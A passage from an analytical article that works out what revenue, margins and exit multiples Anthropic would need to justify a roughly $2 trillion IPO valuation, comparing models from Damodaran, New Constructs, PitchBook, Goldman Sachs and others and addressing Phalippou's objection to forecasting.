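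The multiple of 25 is a generous assumption, because it means that buyers in 2036 still expect strong growth. Under the steady-growth formula, a company whose new investments earn only the 10% that shareholders require is worth 10 times its earnings. A lower multiple in 2036 raises the required profit:

| Price in 2036 | Profit needed | Revenue at a 25% margin | Revenue at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
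| 25 times earnings | $207 billion | $830 billion | $2.07 trillion |
| 18 times earnings | $288 billion | $1.15 trillion | $2.88 trillion |
| 10 times earnings | $519 billion | $2.07 trillion | $5.19 trillion |

Chan Ahn made a similar calculation for Webull, a brokerage, using a 10% annual return, a multiple of 25 and a free cash flow margin of 25%. He found that Anthropic would need $725 billion of revenue in 2036. This is somewhat less than $830 billion, perhaps because he also counted cash that shareholders receive before then. With a 13% return, his figure rises to about $950 billion.

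The worked example leaves out dilution, among other things. A fully diluted price of $2 trillion includes the options and stock awards that exist today, but not those Anthropic will grant later or any new shares it may sell. If the share count grows 2% a year, there will be 22% more shares in 2036. The company would then have to be worth $6.32 trillion and earn $253 billion for today's buyer to get the same return.

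The calculation also leaves out the chance of failure. A 10% return has to be the average over good and bad outcomes, so if there is a one-in-three chance that the shares end up worthless, Anthropic must be worth $7.78 trillion and earn $311 billion in the other cases. Dividends and share buybacks before 2036 would lower these figures, since shareholders would already have part of their return.

### The published models

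Damodaran published a valuation two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he valued the company at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue near $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%.

New Constructs' *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) appeared on 6 October and relied on press accounts of the draft prospectus. It used a reverse discounted cash flow model to calculate that a $2 trillion valuation required revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035. Dina also gives the model's two lower cases, in which Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion if revenue grows 36% a year from 2028 and $144 billion if it grows 20% a year.

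In June, PitchBook worked backward from the $965 billion valuation and found that it required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The most optimistic revenue forecast came from Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led the IPO. Its analysts expected $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, citing Bloomberg).

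The growth rates below start from revenue of about $50 billion in 2026. The revenue in New Constructs' low case is calculated from that case's profit and margin.

| Model | Value | Revenue | Growth a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $2 trillion | $830 billion in 2036 | 32% | 25% net |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 | 35% | 27.5% operating, before tax |
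| New Constructs, $2 trillion case | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 61% | 10% operating, after tax |
| New Constructs, low case | $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 27% | rises to 20% operating, after tax |
| PitchBook | $965 billion | $345–450 billion in 2030 | 62–73% | 30–35% free cash flow |
| Goldman Sachs | none published | $685 billion in 2030 | 92% | free cash flow turns positive in 2030 |

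Goldman earned fees for selling the shares, so it had a direct interest in a forecast that made them attractive. New Constructs sells stock research, and a report with "most ridiculous" in its title also advertises the firm. But it has been right with such a warning before. In 2019 it used the same title for a report on WeWork, an office-rental company that cancelled its IPO a few weeks later. PitchBook, which Morningstar owns, also sells research. Damodaran publishes his valuations for free on his blog.

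### How much revenue is possible

Damodaran estimates Anthropic's revenue from the size of the market for AI products and services and the share Anthropic wins. His estimates for 2036 range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. If Anthropic's value is roughly proportional to its revenue, its value would range from about $300 billion to $2.2 trillion. A $2 trillion price would require about $1.35 trillion of revenue, close to his best case.

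Needham, an investment bank not involved in the IPO, was more optimistic. It started coverage with a buy rating and a price target of $150. A price target is the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year. At $150 a share, Anthropic would be worth $2.73 trillion on the fully diluted share count. Needham argues, according to the summary in 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026), that the AI market could reach 10% of a $56 trillion global labour market, and that Anthropic leads the AI market through economies of scale and a premium brand.

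Needham's market is 10% of $56 trillion, or $5.6 trillion a year. Using the example's multiple of 25 and net margin of 25%, a buyer at $2.73 trillion who wants to earn 10% a year needs Anthropic to have about $1.13 trillion of revenue in 2036, a fifth of that market. A leading supplier could conceivably win that share, but the estimate of the market's size is weaker. Wages measure what employers pay for work today. If AI does the same work much more cheaply, most of the $5.6 trillion could become savings for customers instead of revenue for AI companies. Readers could make the same mistake of sizing the market from wages with Anthropic's prospectus, which values knowledge work at more than $40 trillion and defines that value as knowledge workers' wages.

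Other analysts set lower targets. Dina reports an average of about $116 across five buy ratings on the first trading day, or $2.11 trillion fully diluted. *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (MarketWatch, 2026) describe two more positive ratings, the second from Baird with a target 13% above the market price. On this evidence, the backers' $2 trillion was well within the range of professional opinion. But the first-day average included only analysts who recommended the shares. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global started coverage the same day without giving a rating or a target.

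Goldman's forecast shows how quickly revenue would have to rise in the near term. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) reposts a social media summary of the forecast, which puts revenue at $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. If revenue grew at a constant rate from 2027 to 2029, it would reach about $245 billion in 2028, about a quarter more than the $190 billion to $200 billion Anthropic itself forecast. It is unusual for a bank to forecast so much more revenue than the company whose shares it is selling, but Anthropic's forecast was already circulating in August and may have been out of date.

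If Goldman's forecast for 2030 is right, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow only about 3% a year afterwards to reach the worked example's $830 billion. Anthropic would still have to turn a quarter of that revenue into profit.

Cape Fear Advisors instead estimated the annual return for a buyer at $2 trillion. It assumed one more year of Anthropic's own growth, followed by growth at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. If revenue in that first year were $193 billion, the lowest result from eight growth rates in the prospectus, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If the third quarter's slowdown continued and revenue were only $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. The $82 billion case now looks too pessimistic, because a year at November's run rate would bring in $81 billion even without growth.

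### How much of the revenue becomes profit

New Constructs assumes a 10% after-tax margin in its $2 trillion case because it thinks AI models are becoming a commodity. Its main evidence is an index of AI token prices, which fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.97 at the end of August. It reasons that a company with negative margins at the old prices will never make money at the lower ones.

Anthropic's accounts for the same months don't fit that argument well. Its price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by only about 3.4%, so most of the fall in the index must have come from other companies' models or from customers choosing cheaper ones. The margin of -175% that New Constructs cites was for 2025, and Anthropic came close to breaking even over the first nine months of 2026.

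Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, makes a better argument for low margins. He compares AI models to films, because a studio's success depends on its next one. Anthropic says each release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If customers pay that much less per task, they must buy 33% to 82% more tasks to keep revenue level. So far they have bought far more than that. After a price cut on Opus 4.5 in November 2025, quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. But Armstrong points out that volume has to keep growing faster than prices fall indefinitely, while Anthropic signs contracts for computing power years in advance. In his view, a buyer has to believe the company can make better models than everyone else "essentially until the end of days".

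Research computing took roughly 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If competition keeps it there, a high gross margin won't produce a high profit. If it falls to 15% of revenue while other costs keep their share, the operating margin rises by 25 percentage points. According to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*, the research firm Melius forecasts an operating margin above 30% and long-run earnings of more than $5 a share, partly because it expects research to take a smaller share of revenue. Its target price is $155, or 31 times earnings of $5 a share. With 18.2 billion shares, those earnings total $91 billion, less than half the profit that the worked example requires for a lower price. The target therefore depends on either much higher profits later or a buyer willing to pay an unusually high multiple.

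PitchBook also assumes that Anthropic's other costs will shrink relative to revenue. It assumes a gross margin of 40% to 50%, counting research computing as a direct cost, and a free cash flow margin of 30% to 35%. That leaves about 10% to 15% of revenue for salaries, marketplace fees, taxes and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's non-computing costs were 33% of revenue, excluding the donation charge. Its gross margin was within PitchBook's range, but its free cash flow margin would still have to rise substantially.

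Goldman forecasts high revenue, but it expects computing to cost nearly $400 billion in 2030, about 58% of revenue, the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. It also expects free cash flow to turn positive only after 2029, a delay that PitchBook had listed among its reasons to turn negative on the company.

### New Constructs' case with a higher margin

The assumed profit margin accounts for more of the difference between models of what $2 trillion requires than any other assumption. New Constructs' forecast can be used to show this. It assumes that revenue grows 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and 56% a year from 2028 to 2035, and that after-tax operating profit is 10% of revenue from the start. A simple model with a 10% discount rate, no reinvestment and no growth after 2035 values that forecast at $1.99 trillion, almost the same as New Constructs' figure. The firm may have used different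 inputs, but the match is close enough for a test.

The next table keeps the price and the revenue for 2026 and 2027 unchanged, raises the margin, and solves for the growth that is still necessary:

| After-tax margin | Growth a year, 2028–2035 | Revenue in 2035 | Profit in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | $3.5 trillion | $354 billion |
| 15% | 48% | $2.3 trillion | $344 billion |
| 20% | 42% | $1.7 trillion | $336 billion |
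| 25% | 38% | $1.3 trillion | $328 billion |

Raising the margin from 10% to 20% cuts the required revenue from $3.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion. The cut is slightly more than half because Anthropic also earns more in the early years. Damodaran's margin is about 21% after a 25% tax rate, so using his margin for both estimates removes most of the gap between his $1 trillion and New Constructs' $3.6 trillion. New Constructs' comparison with the world's largest companies is also much weaker at the higher margin. Revenue of $3.6 trillion is 1.4 times what Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle now take in together, while $1.7 trillion is about two-thirds of that total, though still more than any company has ever taken in.

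A higher margin does not lower the required profit much. It stays above $320 billion in every row, well over the $207 billion in the worked example, because the simple model stops all growth in 2035 and so assumes that buyers that year pay 10 times profit rather than 25. At a 10% margin, raising the multiple to 25 would reduce the required revenue from $3.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Raising the margin to 25% instead would reduce it to $1.3 trillion. The final multiple therefore matters nearly as much as the margin, although commentators discuss it much less.

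The $144 billion case ends with a 20% margin, close to Damodaran's, so the margin does not explain its low value. Slower growth explains some of the gap, since revenue in 2035 is less than half of his figure for 2036. But under the simple model, that revenue would be worth about $610 billion with a 20% margin from 2027, or about $520 billion if the margin rose steadily from zero in 2026. New Constructs must have assumed years of heavy losses before reaching 20% or made large deductions. It lists Anthropic's $518 billion of computing contracts as liabilities, but subtracting them from the value would count the same cost twice if the margins already include computing. Anthropic's operating loss so far in 2026 is only 4% of revenue, so $144 billion looks too low even for an investor who accepts the slow growth.

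### The last year, the discount rate and reinvestment

Damodaran's forecast also shows how much the valuation depends on the final multiple. At a 25% tax rate, his revenue and margin give $206 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2036, almost exactly what the worked example requires for $2 trillion, but he values Anthropic at only $1.48 trillion. Growing at his discount rate of 9.74%, that value would reach $3.75 trillion in 2036, or 18 times that year's profit. The implied multiple is a little lower, because the $3.75 trillion includes cash that Anthropic already holds or produces before then. At 25 times profit, his forecast would support a price of about $2 trillion today.

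Two people can agree on Anthropic's profit in ten years and still differ by half a trillion dollars on its value, because they disagree about what happens after 2036, in particular how long the company can earn more on its investments than shareholders require. Investors call whatever protects these excess returns from competitors a moat. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, written for Morningstar, Khan (2026) rates Anthropic's moat as narrow. He is confident that the company can earn excess returns for ten years, mainly because of its research skill and the cost advantage from its long-term computing contracts. A multiple of 25 in 2036 requires excess returns to continue well beyond those ten years.

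PitchBook's detailed forecast ends even earlier, in 2030. After that, it assumes free cash flow grows only 3% a year, which PitchBook calls a conservative convention for a company still growing fast, and it discounts at 12%. Under those assumptions, a price of $965 billion requires $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. A price of $2 trillion would require about $250 billion to $280 billion, and revenue of $715 billion to $930 billion at the same margins. Goldman's revenue forecast of $685 billion falls just short of that range. But Goldman expects free cash flow to have only just turned positive in 2030, so a model that stops growth that year would give Anthropic almost no value. The model's final year has to come after the heavy spending on growth has ended, or temporary investment will be counted as a permanent cost.

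The discount rate makes less difference. In the worked example, if an investor wants a 12% return instead of 10%, the revenue needed at a 25% margin rises by a fifth, from $830 billion to $994 billion.

Damodaran's model assumes $1 of new investment for every $3 of additional yearly sales, so growing sales to $1 trillion a year takes about $320 billion of capital. That is low for a company that needs so much equipment, and is realistic only if suppliers own most of the equipment and rent it to Anthropic. The operating margin already includes that rent. If Anthropic had to invest $1 for each additional dollar of yearly sales, the extra spending would lower its value today by roughly $300 billion. The net effect would be smaller, because Anthropic wouldn't pay rent on equipment it owned.

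### Phalippou's objection

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks nobody should make these calculations for Anthropic. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), published the day after the company set its price range, he argues that the inputs to a discounted cash flow (DCF) model matter far more than its mathematics, and that nobody has usable inputs for this company. Anthropic's main product did not exist in its current form a few years ago, and the leader in its industry can change within months. A mature electricity utility may be predictable enough for such a forecast, but he asks what evidence would let anyone attach meaningful probabilities to the outcomes for Anthropic.

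His evidence for the last point is a ranking from Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic, in first place with 1,503, from OpenAI in fourth. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Arena measures what people like in a chat, but Anthropic earns most of its money from programming and other business work, where the differences between models can be larger.

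The record of past forecasts supports him more strongly. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue gave prospective investors a model that valued Anthropic at $1.995 trillion in 2030. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reports that the model forecast revenue of $18 billion for 2026 and a year-end run rate of $30 billion. Anthropic passed that run rate in April, and its revenue for the year will probably be nearly three times the forecast. Coatue was optimistic about the company and had an incentive to make the numbers attractive, yet its forecast was far too low for a year that had already begun. A forecast for 2036 therefore deserves little confidence in either direction.

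At a discount rate of 10%, raising the perpetual growth rate from 3% to 3.5% increases the terminal value by about 8%. Phalippou therefore overstates its effect when he suggests that it probably accounts for the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation. The profit margin and the length of the growth period can change the terminal value by far more, and investors can collect evidence about both.

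The main reply to Phalippou is that investors can't avoid forecasting Anthropic's profits. Deciding whether to pay $2 trillion means judging, at least implicitly, whether profits will be large enough to justify the price. Phalippou's own valuation of less than $1 billion is also a forecast, and an extreme one. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, so his figure implies that the company will lose practically all of it before shareholders benefit.

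He also calculates that, at 25 times earnings, $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. This is right only if the profit arrives now. A buyer who waits until 2036 and wants a 10% annual return needs $145 billion of profit and $726 billion of revenue. Applying a discount rate to account for the wait strengthens his case against the price.

Phalippou accepts valuation models in private equity, where a buyer writes a business plan, sets a target return and works out the highest price that would still achieve it. A reverse DCF applies similar reasoning to a listed share. It states what would have to happen in 2036 for the price to pay off, without predicting that it will happen.

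Some of the missing probabilities can be inferred from the price. If Anthropic will end up in either Damodaran's worst case, worth about $300 billion today, or his best, worth about $2.2 trillion, a buyer at $2 trillion must be nearly 90% sure of the best case to justify the price. A buyer at the IPO price needs to be only 63% sure.
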